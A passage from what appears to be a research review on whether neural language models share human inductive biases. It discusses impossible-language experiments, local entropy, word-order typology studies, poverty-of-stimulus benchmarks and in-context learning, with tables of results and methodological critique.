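| First | She feed the old dog every S morning | She feed the old dog S every morning |
| First | She feed the dog with three S legs | She feed the dog with three legs S |
| Second | She feed the old dog S | She feed S the old dog |
| Second | She often feed the old S dog | She often feed S the old dog |

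Hunter acknowledges problems with both pairs. In the first pair, researchers must decide what counts as the verb's object or its equivalent, which is unclear in phrases like "look up the number" and "behave well". They must also leave out sentences that have neither. In the second pair, the constituent rule always puts the marker after a verb, while the counting rule can put it after any kind of word, so the constituent rule is easier to learn for a reason unrelated to constituents.

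The first pair has two further weaknesses. If most objects are shorter than four words, the constituent rule usually puts the marker closer to the verb, and a model that simply prefers short distances would favour that rule. Researchers could correct for this by choosing sentences in which the two rules put the marker at similar distances on average. They would also need a parser, a program that identifies constituents, to place the markers in the constituent language. The parser's mistakes would affect only that language and make it look harder. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar noise problem in their own edited corpora.

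In their 2025 commentary, Kallini and Potts welcome Hunter's pairs as new test cases and ask what class of models could capture the difference between rules based on counting and rules based on constituents. They do not defend the original comparison. Neither they nor Hunter reports training a model on the pairs, and Hunter is careful not to predict the result.

The original experiment still shows that GPT-2 has more difficulty learning to place a marker four words after the verb than right after it. The two languages have essentially the same entropy, so the difficulty comes from GPT-2. But a bias toward short distances would explain this just as well as a bias against counting.

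### Local entropy

Someya and colleagues tested whether a preference for short distances could explain a whole range of results. They measured how predictable each token is from only the few tokens before it, which they call m-local entropy:

H_m = −Σ_c P(c) Σ_y P(y | c) log₂ P(y | c)

Here c is a sequence of m − 1 tokens and y is the token that follows it. With m = 4, the formula gives the average surprisal for someone who knows the language perfectly but can see only the last three tokens. The idea comes from a theory of human reading in which a word is hard to process if readers cannot easily predict it from their imperfect memory of the context.

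A reversible reordering can change local entropy while leaving overall entropy the same. For example, choosing two letters at random, each a or b, and writing each one twice in a row gives the strings aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. Swapping the second and third letters gives aaaa, abab, baba and bbbb. Both languages have an entropy of 2 bits per string. In the first, a letter matches the one before it five times out of six, so the 2-local entropy within strings is 0.65 bits. In the second, the previous letter doesn't help predict the next one, so the 2-local entropy is 1 bit. Only a learner with a limited view of the context should find the second language harder.

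In their first experiment, Someya and colleagues altered about 200,000 sentences of newspaper English in 123 reversible ways. They trained a four-layer transformer and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on each version, using five random seeds for each. The table shows the estimated 4-local entropy.

| Version of the corpus | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 |
| Full reversal | 2.98 |
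| Shuffle within blocks of three | 3.68 |
| Even and odd positions separated | about 3.75 |
| Shuffle within blocks of seven | 4.03 |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 4.60 |

Full reversal barely changes local entropy because neighbouring words stay neighbours. This may be why models often learn reversed text almost as well as ordinary text. Across all the versions, 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in final loss for both the LSTM and the transformer. Because overall entropy was fixed, these differences in loss must come from the models.

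The 92% figure probably overstates the case. Of the 124 corpora, 120 are shuffles of the same English text that differ only in block size and random seed, so any measure that rises with the amount of shuffling would do well. The local entropy estimates may also be inaccurate. Someya and colleagues checked their method on artificial languages with 32 or 48 symbols, where the error for m = 4 was about 1.5%. English has tens of thousands of words, and most four-word sequences are rare, so the error could be much larger.

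In a second experiment, Someya and colleagues generated 225 languages from random automata rather than from English. These automata are simple machines that move between a fixed number of states and emit a symbol at each move. Local entropy could be calculated exactly. Overall entropy now varied between languages, so they subtracted it from the loss and compared the remainder, called excess loss.

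Within groups of 25 languages that had the same number of states and symbols, the correlation between 3-local entropy and excess loss ranged from 0.37 to 0.86 for the transformer and from 0.12 to 0.70 for the LSTM. Local entropy therefore accounted for 14 to 74% of the variation in excess loss (the squared correlation) for the transformer and 1 to 49% for the LSTM. Every correlation was positive, but local entropy predicted excess loss much less well than in the first experiment, especially for the LSTM.

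Subtracting overall entropy doesn't completely remove its influence. A language with high overall entropy also tends to have high local entropy, and such a language may be harder to learn from 20,000 examples for other reasons. The first experiment controls overall entropy better and the second uses more varied languages, so the best test would apply reversible reorderings to many unrelated languages.

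Someya and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that other biases may matter too, but local entropy explains Kallini and colleagues' ranking more simply than a continuum of impossibility does. Tests for a bias towards constituents should therefore use languages with equal local entropy, because otherwise a preference for short distances could produce the same result.

### Rebuilding English from altered text

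*Language Re-generation* tested whether models can turn altered text back into ordinary English. It took models that Kallini and colleagues had trained on altered text and trained each one further on up to 100,000 pairs of altered and original sentences. It used two sets of sentences, one from conversation that averaged about 12 words per sentence and one from books that averaged over 40.

The table shows how often the models restored a sentence exactly. It also gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the grammatical links between words in the models' output matched those in the original.

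| Alteration | Exact, conversation | Links, conversation | Exact, books | Links, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal after a marker | 29% | 0.67 | 52% | 0.84 |
| Shuffle within blocks of three | 17% | 0.53 | 25% | 0.77 |
| Random shuffle | 23% | 0.51 | 1% | 0.14 |

The study concludes that text becomes harder to restore the more an alteration separates related words. But a random shuffle also destroys information. A sentence of 12 different words has about 479 million possible orders, and one of 40 words has vastly more. Several may make good sense, and no model could determine which was the original. The collapse on books therefore reflects the task as well as the model. The study also describes the shuffle within blocks as random in one place and reversible in another. If it was random, it also destroyed some information.

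Partial reversal gives the clearest evidence about the learner. The marker shows exactly where the reversal begins, so a program of a few lines could restore every sentence. But the models restored only 29% of the sentences from conversation and 52% of those from books. The study suggests that sentence length may explain the better result on books, but books and conversation also differ in style and vocabulary.

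When the models restored conversation that had been shuffled within blocks of three, grammatically linked words in their output were on average 2.28 positions apart, compared with 2.49 in the original. This fits a preference for keeping related words close together, but on books the distances were close to those of the original text, so the preference may depend on the material. Fluent output could also be misleading, because after random shuffling, the models' versions of book sentences had nearly natural distances but almost none of the original links.

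### A checklist for a fair pair of test languages

A comparison of two languages is much easier to interpret if the pair meets these conditions:

- The alteration is reversible. If it adds anything random, such as a marker, the same random choices appear in both languages.
- Both corpora contain the same sentences and the same tokens. One tokeniser splits the text before any alteration, and the pieces of a word stay together.
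- Each text begins with a start symbol, so that the loss includes the first token.
- The two rules are about equally complex, and each is the counterpart of the other. A counting rule that moves a marker away from the verb needs a constituent rule that moves it about as far.
- Local entropy is the same for several values of m, or at least close enough that it could not produce the gap.
- Errors by taggers and parsers are equally common in both languages. A sample checked by hand would show whether they are.
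- There is independent evidence that people find one of the languages harder. Without it, the pair can reveal a bias in the model but not whether people share it.

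## Word order preferences in models and in people

In experiments, human learners prefer harmonic word orders, and within noun phrases they prefer to keep the adjective next to the noun. Researchers can look for both preferences in models, but most of the work on models concerns harmony, which depends on the position of heads. The head is the word that determines what kind of phrase it is in, such as the verb in "chase cats" or the preposition in "on tables". Languages that put heads last, like Japanese, are called left-branching because the dependents are to the left of the head. English mostly puts heads first, which makes it mostly right-branching.

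### Languages generated from a grammar

White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, invented languages instead of altering real text. They wrote a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into parts, with a probability for each rule. One rule expands a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, another expands a noun phrase into an adjective and a smaller noun phrase, and so on until only words remain. Six switches reverse the order of the parts in particular rules.

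| Switch | Head last | Head first |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb phrase | dogs bark | bark dogs |
| Object and verb | dogs cats chase | dogs chase cats |
| "That" and its clause | dogs bark that | that dogs bark |
| Preposition and noun phrase | table on | on table |
| Adjective and noun | small cat | cat small |
| Relative clause and noun | milk drinks that cat | cat that drinks milk |

Six switches with two settings each give 64 languages. The vocabulary consists of invented words like "povify", and particles mark the subject (SUB) and the object (OB). With English words in place of the invented ones, a sentence meaning "Neighbours who annoy me said that dogs barked" looks like this under two settings:

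| Setting | Sentence |
|---|---|
| All heads last, roughly as in Japanese | me OB annoy who neighbours SUB dogs SUB barked that said |
| Roughly as in English | neighbours who annoy me OB SUB said that dogs SUB barked |

The probability of a sentence's structure is the product of the probabilities of the rules that generate it:

P(structure) = P(rule 1) × P(rule 2) × … × P(rule k)

A switch changes the order of a rule's parts but not the rule's probability, so each structure has the same probability in all 64 languages. The languages therefore have the same entropy, except where two structures produce the same string in one language but not in another. The method also needs no parser, so parsing errors cannot make one language look harder. Its main drawback is that the sentences make no sense, because the grammar combines any noun with any verb.

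White and Cotterell trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs on each language, giving each model 8,000 sentences. The LSTMs had nearly the same perplexity on all 64 languages. The transformers' perplexity varied much more, and for all six switches it was lower when the head came last.

A model with a preference for harmony would have done better whenever two switches had the same setting. The transformers did better with some matching pairs, such as the subject and object switches, but worse when the object and relative clause switches matched. They also did about as well on object-verb-subject languages, which are extremely rare, as on subject-object-verb languages, the most common type. White and Cotterell concluded that neither architecture's preferences reflect the word order patterns found across human languages.

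### Models with parsers and short memories

Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, asked whether models closer to theories of human sentence processing would match typology better. They trained 23 types of model on 64 languages from nearly the same grammar. They measured how strongly low perplexity correlated with the frequency of each word order, estimated from 1,616 languages in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*.

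Some of these models predicted the structure of the sentence along with its words. A top-down model predicts each phrase before it begins, while a left-corner model predicts it after completing the phrase's first part. Psycholinguists consider the left-corner strategy more human-like, partly because it needs more memory for phrases in the middle of other phrases, and people also find those phrases difficult. Left-corner models generally matched typology better than top-down models. They also did better than models that predicted only words, except among simple recurrent networks, the oldest type and the one with the weakest memory.

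The evidence on memory was weaker. Limited memory improved the match in models that explicitly combine words into phrases, but its effect across all the models was not statistically significant.

None of the models explained why subject-object-verb and subject-verb-object orders are so common. The correlations were consistently higher among languages with the same order of subject, object and verb than across all 64. Object-verb-subject languages were too easy for the models and subject-verb-object languages too hard. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people put subjects first because they attend first to whoever is acting, a tendency that a model could hardly learn from meaningless sentences.

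These results identify biases that could account for part of typology, but they don't show that ordinary transformers have them. The models with parsers were trained on sentences annotated with their correct structure, which children never receive. Kuribayashi and colleagues also warn that their version of the left-corner strategy may favour left-branching languages. The ordinary transformers matched typology better than chance, but they were biased towards left-branching orders and the LSTMs towards right-branching ones, whereas real languages have almost no overall preference.

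### Learning from short sentences

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested their models on the same kinds of sentences they had used for training. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025), El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe instead trained models on sentences of three to eight words and tested them on longer ones. People also learn from short sentences and go on to understand longer ones.

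They built their languages with a categorial grammar, in which each word's category specifies what the word combines with and on which side. For example, an English verb like "chased" has the category

(S\NP)/NP

The forward slash means the verb first takes a noun phrase (NP) on its right, and the backslash means it then takes one on its left to form a sentence (S). Changing the direction of the slashes changes the word order. With an extra setting for whether the subject comes before the object, this grammar covers all six orders of subject, object and verb. White and Cotterell's grammar could not produce verb-subject-object languages because it always kept the verb next to its object.

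The table shows the correlation between low perplexity and typological frequency across 96 languages. A positive number means that the model tended to have lower perplexity on languages with more common word orders.

| Length of test sentences | Transformer | LSTM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–8 words, as in training | 0.28 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| 9–10 words | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
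| 11–20 words | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Both recurrent networks matched typology better on longer sentences than on short ones, while the transformer's correlations fell and were no longer significant. El-Naggar and colleagues see this as support for the idea that limited memory shaped human word order, since the simple recurrent network has the weakest memory of the three. That network was also the only model with a significant match to typology on both of their grammaticality tests, which required scoring a correct sentence higher than one with the wrong case marker or the wrong type of verb.

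The correlations are modest, however. Even the highest, 0.43, accounts for only 18% of the variation in perplexity. The languages are also less closely matched than White and Cotterell's. El-Naggar and colleagues sampled separately from each grammar's own list of permitted sentence patterns, so the languages' entropy may differ. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) found that presenting the shortest sentences first during training lowered all nine correlations.

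### Transformers on 192 invented languages

If a preference measured on invented languages belongs to the architecture, it should also appear when the same architecture learns real ones. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) made this comparison in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*. They extended White and Cotterell's grammar to all six orders of subject, object and verb, and combined these with five switches to get 192 languages. They enlarged the vocabulary from about 1,400 invented words to 50,000, with a few very common words and many rare ones, as in real languages. For each language, they trained ten small GPT-2-style transformers on 5 megabytes of text and another ten on 10 megabytes.

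The transformers again did better on left-branching languages. Average perplexity tended to rise with the number of switches set to right-branching, whatever the order of subject, object and verb. The position of relative clauses had the largest effect. Putting them before the noun, as in "milk drinks that cat", lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 points for models trained on 5 megabytes of text. But in the world's languages, relative clauses come after the noun about four times as often as before it.

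This preference also differs from the human one. Real languages tend to put most heads first or most heads last, and people in experiments likewise favour consistency without favouring either order. But the combinations of switches that were easiest for the transformers had no close counterpart among real languages. Arzt and colleagues also tested several well-known typological tendencies, such as the use of postpositions in subject-object-verb languages. The transformers showed no sign of some and significantly reversed others.

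The models' preferences among the six basic word orders depended on the amount of training text. With 5 megabytes, subject-object-verb languages were easiest on average and verb-subject-object languages were hardest. With 10 megabytes, the three orders that put the verb before the subject were easiest, and subject-verb-object languages were hardest. The preference for left-branching switches was more stable. It held at both data sizes and with a different tokeniser, though it was absent for some languages in the earliest steps of training.

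### The opposite preference on natural languages

For natural languages, Arzt and colleagues used Goldfish, an existing family of GPT-2-style models that each learned a single language. They compared 68 languages for which Goldfish has models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text, with these sizes adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. They tested the models on translations of the same sentences. To keep differences between tokenisers from affecting the comparison, they divided the total surprisal of each translation by the number of characters in the English version.

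The table gives the median number of bits per English character, where lower is better.

| Training text | Subject-verb-object | Subject-object-verb | No dominant order | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| 10 MB | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 | −0.10 |
| 100 MB | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.56 | −0.60 |
| 1 GB | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.33 | −0.76 |

The effect size, Cliff's delta, compares every subject-verb-object language with every subject-object-verb language. At 1 gigabyte, the subject-verb-object language had lower surprisal in 88% of these pairs and higher surprisal in 12%. Subtracting the first share from the second gives a delta of −0.76. Right-branching languages with subject-verb-object order, like English and Spanish, had become the easiest, although the same kind of transformer had preferred left-branching languages in tests on invented languages.

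Arzt and colleagues attribute the models' better performance on subject-verb-object languages to the training data. Of the 19 languages in their comparison with the most digital resources, 14 have this word order, and such languages tend to have cleaner and more varied text. Results from multilingual models support this explanation. The XGLM and mGPT model families also did better on subject-verb-object languages. BLOOM did worse on them, but 21 of its 28 subject-verb-object languages belong to the Niger-Congo family, and most of those had very little training text.

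The languages with no dominant order support the same conclusion. They include German, Dutch, Italian and Greek, and their score at 1 gigabyte is almost identical to that of the subject-verb-object languages. If a fixed subject-verb-object order helped the models, these languages should have scored worse. Like many subject-verb-object languages, they are European in origin and have plenty of good text.

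The statistical controls are less conclusive. Arzt and colleagues adjusted for the complexity of each language's word forms, its level of digital resources, and the share of its training text that came from a large web crawl. After these adjustments, the average gap between the two word orders was no longer significant. But the gap still widened as the training text grew, by 0.038 bits for each roughly eightfold increase, compared with 0.049 bits before the adjustments. It also widened among languages with alphabetic scripts, so differences in writing systems don't explain the widening. Data quality may account for the rest, but they didn't measure it directly, so a real effect of word order remains possible.

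### Making English and Japanese disharmonic

Xu and colleagues studied word order by editing real corpora. This avoids the problems of comparing English with Japanese, which differ in much more than word order, and of inventing a language, which would have no meaning. They chose five pairs of elements whose orders tend to correlate across languages: verb and object, preposition and noun phrase, auxiliary and verb, "be" and the words it links to the subject, and noun and possessor. In each edited corpus, they reversed one pair and left the rest of the grammar alone.

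English puts most heads first and Japanese puts them last, so reversing the order of a head and its dependent makes English more left-branching and Japanese more right-branching. If left-branching order is easier for a model to learn, the edits should make English easier and Japanese harder. If the model instead has a bias toward harmony, meaning consistent head order, they should make both languages harder.

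Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LTG-BERT on 100 million words of each version. LTG-BERT is a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The table shows how many of the five edits made a language significantly harder.

| Measure | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at the end of training | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Perplexity throughout training | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
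| Choosing the correct order of the pair | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

For the last measure, each model chose between two versions of a sentence that differed only in the order of the relevant pair. The models trained on edited text learned the new orders well, but models trained on the real language learned its orders more accurately. The real-language models also did significantly better in six of the ten comparisons on broader tests of grammar.

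This pattern fits a preference for harmony better than a preference for left-branching, which would have made the edited English easier to learn. The perplexities are even weak evidence of a preference for right-branching, since making English more left-branching slowed learning, while making Japanese more right-branching had no significant effect.

Each significance test on final perplexity compared only six pairs of runs, so it could reach significance only if all six differed in the same direction. The tests on the whole of training used 72 pairs of scores, but these came from the same six pairs of runs at 12 stages, so the tests make the results look more certain than they are.

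Xu and colleagues warn that their edited sentences contain noise because the parser that found the phrases to swap made mistakes. For example, in a sentence beginning "he was active in", the program moved "was" just past "active" instead of to the end of the sentence. In samples the researchers checked by hand, about 80% of the swaps were correct for most pairs, but fewer than 60% were correct for the pair with "be". They also rated the edited sentences for overall validity, and every pair averaged above 4 out of 5.

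These errors exist only in the edited corpora, so they could make disharmonic languages look harder even to a learner with no preference for harmony. They also affect the choice between two orders, because the same program produced the test sentences. Xu and colleagues reply that final perplexities were mostly similar, which suggests that the edited text was about as predictable as the original. This is some reassurance, but errors in a few words per sentence might barely change an average over all words.

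Even without noise, the models might be responding to distance more than to harmony. In "lives in the house", the preposition is next to the verb, but in "lives the house in", two words separate them. Harmonic orders often keep related heads close together, so a preference for information locality could look like a preference for harmony. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring these distances in their corpora next.

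Like Ziv and colleagues, they reason that a human-like preference in a model weakens the case for a language-specific bias in people. They add that transformers also work well on images and protein sequences, which suggests that the design is not specific to language.

### Noun phrases and Universal 20

Yang and colleagues tested word order within noun phrases by editing real text. They started from Universal 20, a generalisation published by the linguist Joseph Greenberg in 1963, which implies that some orders of determiner, numeral, adjective and noun do not occur. Their parser could analyse four of their languages well enough for this test. In each of these, English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, they rewrote all the noun phrases to follow one of five fixed orders.

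| Order, with English words | Languages that use it |
|---|---|
| the three interesting books | Many |
| the three books interesting | Many |
| the interesting books three | Few |
| books three the interesting | None known |
| interesting three books the | None known |

The three attested orders keep the adjective next to the noun, which people prefer in experiments. The two unattested orders separate them, so a learner with the human preference should find those two harder.

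GPT-2's perplexity, however, did not differ significantly between attested and unattested orders, and it was slightly lower on all five versions than on real English. Yang and colleagues attribute the low perplexities to the lower entropy of a fixed order. Real English usually follows the first order in the table but allows exceptions like "a beautiful five days", which a fixed order removes. Even English rewritten in its own usual order had lower perplexity than the original.

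The lower entropy makes the comparison with real text unfair, but it affects the comparison among the five rewritten versions much less, because they all impose a fixed order on the same phrases. The lack of a difference between attested and unattested orders is therefore evidence against a strong human-like preference in GPT-2.

A more specific test gave a different answer. Yang and colleagues paired each original sentence with its rewritten version and calculated

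score = share of pairs in which the model of the real language prefers the original − share in which the model of the rewritten language prefers the rewritten version

A positive score means that the real order was learned more reliably. The score was positive in all four languages for both unattested orders. For the attested orders, it was positive in English and Chinese but mixed in Italian and Portuguese.

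This is some evidence that GPT-2 generalises less well from unattested orders, but in English and Chinese it also did better with the real text than with rewritten text that had attested orders. Something else about the rewriting, such as parsing errors, may have lowered the scores. Perplexity is averaged over every word, so it could hide a difference that shows up in the test. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also compared pairs of orders and found a human-like preference overall. However, the preference was strongest for demonstratives with numerals, whereas in people it is typically strongest for demonstratives with adjectives.

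### What the opposite answers imply

The results for invented and natural languages conflict less than they seem to. Arzt and colleagues trained models on at most 10 megabytes of text in invented languages, because the Goldfish models for larger amounts of text have more layers. The clear advantage for natural languages with subject-verb-object order appears at 100 megabytes and above, so the opposite preferences come from models of different sizes, trained on very different amounts of text. At 5 megabytes, where the models are closely matched, the transformers preferred left-branching in invented languages and had no clear preference in natural ones.

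The left-branching preference is a poor guide to how transformers learn real languages. It did not appear clearly in natural languages at any data size, and the results on edited English are evidence against it. The advantage for subject-verb-object languages does not show an architectural bias, since these languages also have more and better text.

Meaning is one likely reason for the difference. In the invented languages, the transformers predicted subjects most easily and verbs least easily, while in the natural languages it was the reverse. After "the dog", a model of English can give "barked" a higher probability than "evaporated", but in a language where any noun goes with any verb, the subject gives no such clue. Word order determines which clues a learner has when it reaches each word. The same transformer design could therefore handle one order better in meaningless text and another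 in meaningful text.

An architectural bias measured on meaningless sentences may then be real but apply only to such sentences. Volunteers in the harmony experiments learned tiny languages whose phrases described pictures, whereas White and Cotterell's languages are much larger and have no meanings. A mismatch between model and human preferences could therefore come from the languages as well as the learners.

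Researchers could test this explanation by adding meaning to the invented languages in stages. The grammar could first make some verbs more likely after some nouns, then make adjectives depend on the nouns they describe, while keeping every structure equally probable under all the switch settings. If the left-branching preference faded as these links grew stronger, it would have depended on the lack of meaning. If it persisted, the natural-language results would more likely be due to the amount or quality of the text, or the size of the models.

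## Tests of how learners generalise from incomplete evidence

A learning curve shows how well a model learns patterns that appear in its training text. Researchers can also remove the examples that would decide between two rules and see which rule the learner applies, as in the zebra question. People and models can both take such a test, so their results are easier to compare. However, it is hard to know what other evidence each learner had. Volunteers already know their native language, and a model that has never seen a particular construction has usually seen many related ones.

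### Forming questions

Researchers have tested networks on the zebra question in several forms. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy and Frank (2018) trained recurrent networks on a small fragment of English. Some designs tended to learn the structure rule, even though nothing restricted them to rules based on phrase structure. They did so more often when verbs in the fragment agreed with their subjects, because agreement is a clue to structure. In "the zebra that the dogs chase does chuckle", "does" is singular because of "zebra", even though "dogs" is closer. In the larger 2020 comparison, however, most of the successful designs favoured the position rule.

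McCoy and Frank concluded from the 2018 experiment that clues in the language, together with the implicit biases of some network designs, might be enough for a learner to find the structure rule. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* therefore oversimplifies when it lists the experiment among the failures of networks without explicit structural biases.

Most early networks read a complete statement and produced the matching question. Ahuja and colleagues' models learned the structure rule in 2025 with a more realistic objective, ordinary next-word prediction. If changing the objective can change the rule that a network learns, an experiment with only one objective cannot establish the architecture's bias. Longer training, more varied sentences and information about meaning have also helped networks learn the structure rule in other experiments, though most of these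 successes come from artificial data.

### Child-sized text with the answers removed

According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children hear too little evidence to choose between rules like these, so an innate bias must guide them. By one estimate, fewer than one in a thousand sentences addressed to children would settle the zebra question. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* examines this argument with a benchmark called PoSH-Bench, which covers question formation and three other patterns:

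- **Binding.** "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- **Islands.** English speakers cannot move a question word out of certain phrases, which linguists call islands. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **"Wanna".** "When do you wanna laugh?" is grammatical, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not, because "who" is the person laughing.

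About three quarters of the training text was transcribed speech, and the dataset sizes matched a young child's exposure to language. One version had no sentences that directly supported the correct rules. Another had such sentences at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for binding. A model was correct on a pair if its perplexity was lower for the grammatical sentence, so guessing would give 50%.

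The table shows the results after 50 million words for a transformer and a 5-gram model, which counts short sequences and predicts each word from only the previous four.

| Pattern | Transformer, direct evidence removed | Transformer, direct evidence kept | 5-gram model, direct evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 54% | 54% | 57% |
| Binding | 65% | 62% | 43% |
| Islands | 72% | 76% | 61% |
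| "Wanna" | 85% | 75% | 75% |

The transformer scored significantly above chance on all four patterns without direct evidence of them in training, even after only 10 million words. But the 5-gram model did better on questions, although it cannot represent phrase structure. The test pairs must therefore contain clues in short stretches of words, so the transformer's 54% on questions is little evidence that it learned the structure rule. Its score on "wanna" is also less impressive given the 5-gram model's 75%. Binding provides the best evidence of generalisation, since the 5-gram model scored below chance on it.

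Removing the direct evidence made no consistent difference, but there was little of it to remove. The questions that provide this evidence are long and complex, so removing them made the text simpler on average. It also left fewer questions overall, so those with "wanna" made up a larger share of the remaining questions. The models must have relied mostly on indirect evidence from related sentences, but the experiment does not identify which sentences helped.

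Children improve on questions as they get older, but the transformers did not improve with more text. In a 1987 experiment, children under about four and a half were right 38% of the time, and older children 80%. The transformers stayed between 52% and 55% as their text grew from 10 to 100 million words. These percentages are not directly comparable, because children in such studies produce sentences or act them out, while the models only compared two sentences. But the lack of improvement over a tenfold increase in text is a real difference. The released version of GPT-2 reached 79%, but it learned from 40 gigabytes of text, far more than any child hears.

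Another experiment gave small transformers extra biases and trained them on 10 million words. Some trained first on strings of matching brackets. Others had to direct their attention along grammatical links that a parser had found. Others started with a penalty on attending to distant words. This penalty shrank by 40% with each pass through the text, to imitate a child's growing memory.

The parser-guided models did best on three broad tests of grammar, but no single bias helped consistently with the four patterns in PoSH-Bench. Parser guidance helped with questions and binding, while brackets combined with the distance penalty helped with islands. The biases that improve a model's grammar in general may therefore differ from those that help children learn these patterns.

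### Noun phrases with one modifier at a time

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld created a gap in the evidence like the one in Culbertson and Adger's experiment with people. They searched about six million Wikipedia sentences for nouns with more than one kind of modifier (demonstrative, numeral or adjective). They found about 148,000 such sentences and replaced each with versions in which the noun kept only one modifier. For example, "these two dogs barked" would become "these dogs barked" and "two dogs barked".

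They trained transformers in three sizes, with five random seeds for each, and tested them on 150 phrases in context. For each phrase they calculated

preference = log P(two fluffy dogs | context) − log P(fluffy two dogs | context)

A positive number means the model preferred the human-like order. The share of phrases with a positive number was 70 to 76% and did not differ significantly between the three sizes.

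The models preferred the same order as adults for each combination of modifiers, but the strength of their preference followed a different pattern. It was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", where the two smaller model sizes chose the human-like order 94% of the time, and weakest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs", where adults' preference is typically strongest.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also tested whether the models simply keep words next to the nouns they often occur with. They measured this association with pointwise mutual information:

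association = log [P(noun, modifier) / (P(noun) × P(modifier))]

The measure is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. In the training text, it averaged 3.2 for adjectives, 2.6 for numerals and 0.8 for demonstratives, which would put adjectives closest to the noun, as in the human-like order. But for individual phrases, the order it predicted matched the models' choices only 52 to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This counts against an explanation based on individual pairs of words. A model could still have learned that adjectives as a class are more closely tied to nouns, which a comparison of individual phrases might miss.

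English text may also have supplied indirect evidence. The filter did not count articles as modifiers, so phrases like "the two dogs" presumably stayed in the training text. "The" and "these" occupy the same place in a noun phrase, so a model that treated them alike could learn that "these two dogs" is better than "two these dogs". This might help explain the strong preference for demonstratives before numerals, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because phrases like "the fluffy dogs" should have helped just as much with "these fluffy dogs".

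The models' test also differed from the human experiment in word order. Culbertson and Adger's volunteers learned a language with the modifiers after the noun, so they could not both copy the English sequence and keep the adjective next to the noun. The models were tested on English, where the two strategies give the same answer. A model that had learned only that demonstratives tend to come early in a phrase would pass part of the test. Training models on text with the modifiers moved after the noun would match the human experiment more closely.

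### Learning in weights and learning in context

Training changes a network's connection weights. This is called learning in weights, and what the network learns this way stays available when it processes other text. A trained transformer can also learn in context, by picking up a pattern from the text it is processing while its weights stay the same. For example, given "katze: cat; hund: dog; vogel: bird; katze:", a model can answer "cat" by copying from earlier in the line, even if it has not learned any German. If the line does not contain the answer, the model needs knowledge stored in its weights.

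Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested which way of learning people and transformers use when two would work. Their experiments involved 530 people. On each trial, volunteers saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to give the digit that belonged to the central picture. During training, the central picture also appeared in the ring, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from it. Volunteers could discover this rule or memorise the digit for each picture.

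The researchers varied how often pictures repeated. They drew them from a distribution in which the picture of rank *k* has probability

P(k) ∝ 1 / k^α

When α was 0, all pictures were equally common, and people saw a different one in each of the 150 trials. When α was 4, one picture appeared in 139 of the 150 trials. One test showed a new picture in both the centre and the ring, so the answer could be worked out only from the rule. Another showed a familiar picture in the centre but not in the ring, so the answer could come only from memory. Guessing among the ten digits would be correct 10% of the time.

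| Training pictures | People, new pictures | People, from memory | Transformers, new pictures | Transformers, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different (α = 0) | 86% | 7% | nearly 100% | about 10% |
| Very repetitive (α = 4) | 17% | 97% | about 10% | nearly 100% |

People and transformers both switched from using the rule to using memory at around α = 1. The human results held up when the experiment was repeated with new volunteers. When half the trials used varied pictures and half used repetitive ones, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people learned to use both the rule and memory.

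People and transformers differed when the varied and repetitive trials came in separate blocks. People who saw the varied pictures first did better on the test with new pictures than people who saw them last, and just as well when answering from memory, so people seem to keep a rule once they have found it. The transformers did not benefit from either order. They learned the strategy that suited the first block, then lost it as they learned the one that suited the second.

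People and transformers applied the rule in partly similar ways. Inside a transformer, one attention step linked every picture in the ring to the digit three places along, and a second found the digit linked to the central picture. In another experiment, volunteers had to move a small window over a blurred screen to see it clearly. Those who had trained on varied pictures usually found the picture that matched the central one and then moved to its digit. Unlike the transformer, they linked only the pair they needed.

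This is among the closest matches between human and transformer experiments, but the amount of training differed greatly. People had 120 to 150 training trials, while each transformer had 5,000 batches of 128, or 640,000 trials. The transformers also received lists of numbers instead of photographs. The task has no grammar, so the similarity in how people and transformers respond to repetition in general need not extend to their preferences among grammatical rules.

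### Invented languages and invented nouns

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, used an artificial language like those in human experiments but tested only transformers. Each core sentence had four words, one from each of four 40-word classes. The third and fourth classes were each divided into four groups of ten, and a word from a group in the third class could be followed only by a word from the matching group in the fourth. A learner could learn the broad classes first and then notice the restrictions, or learn the narrow groups first and then notice what they have in common.

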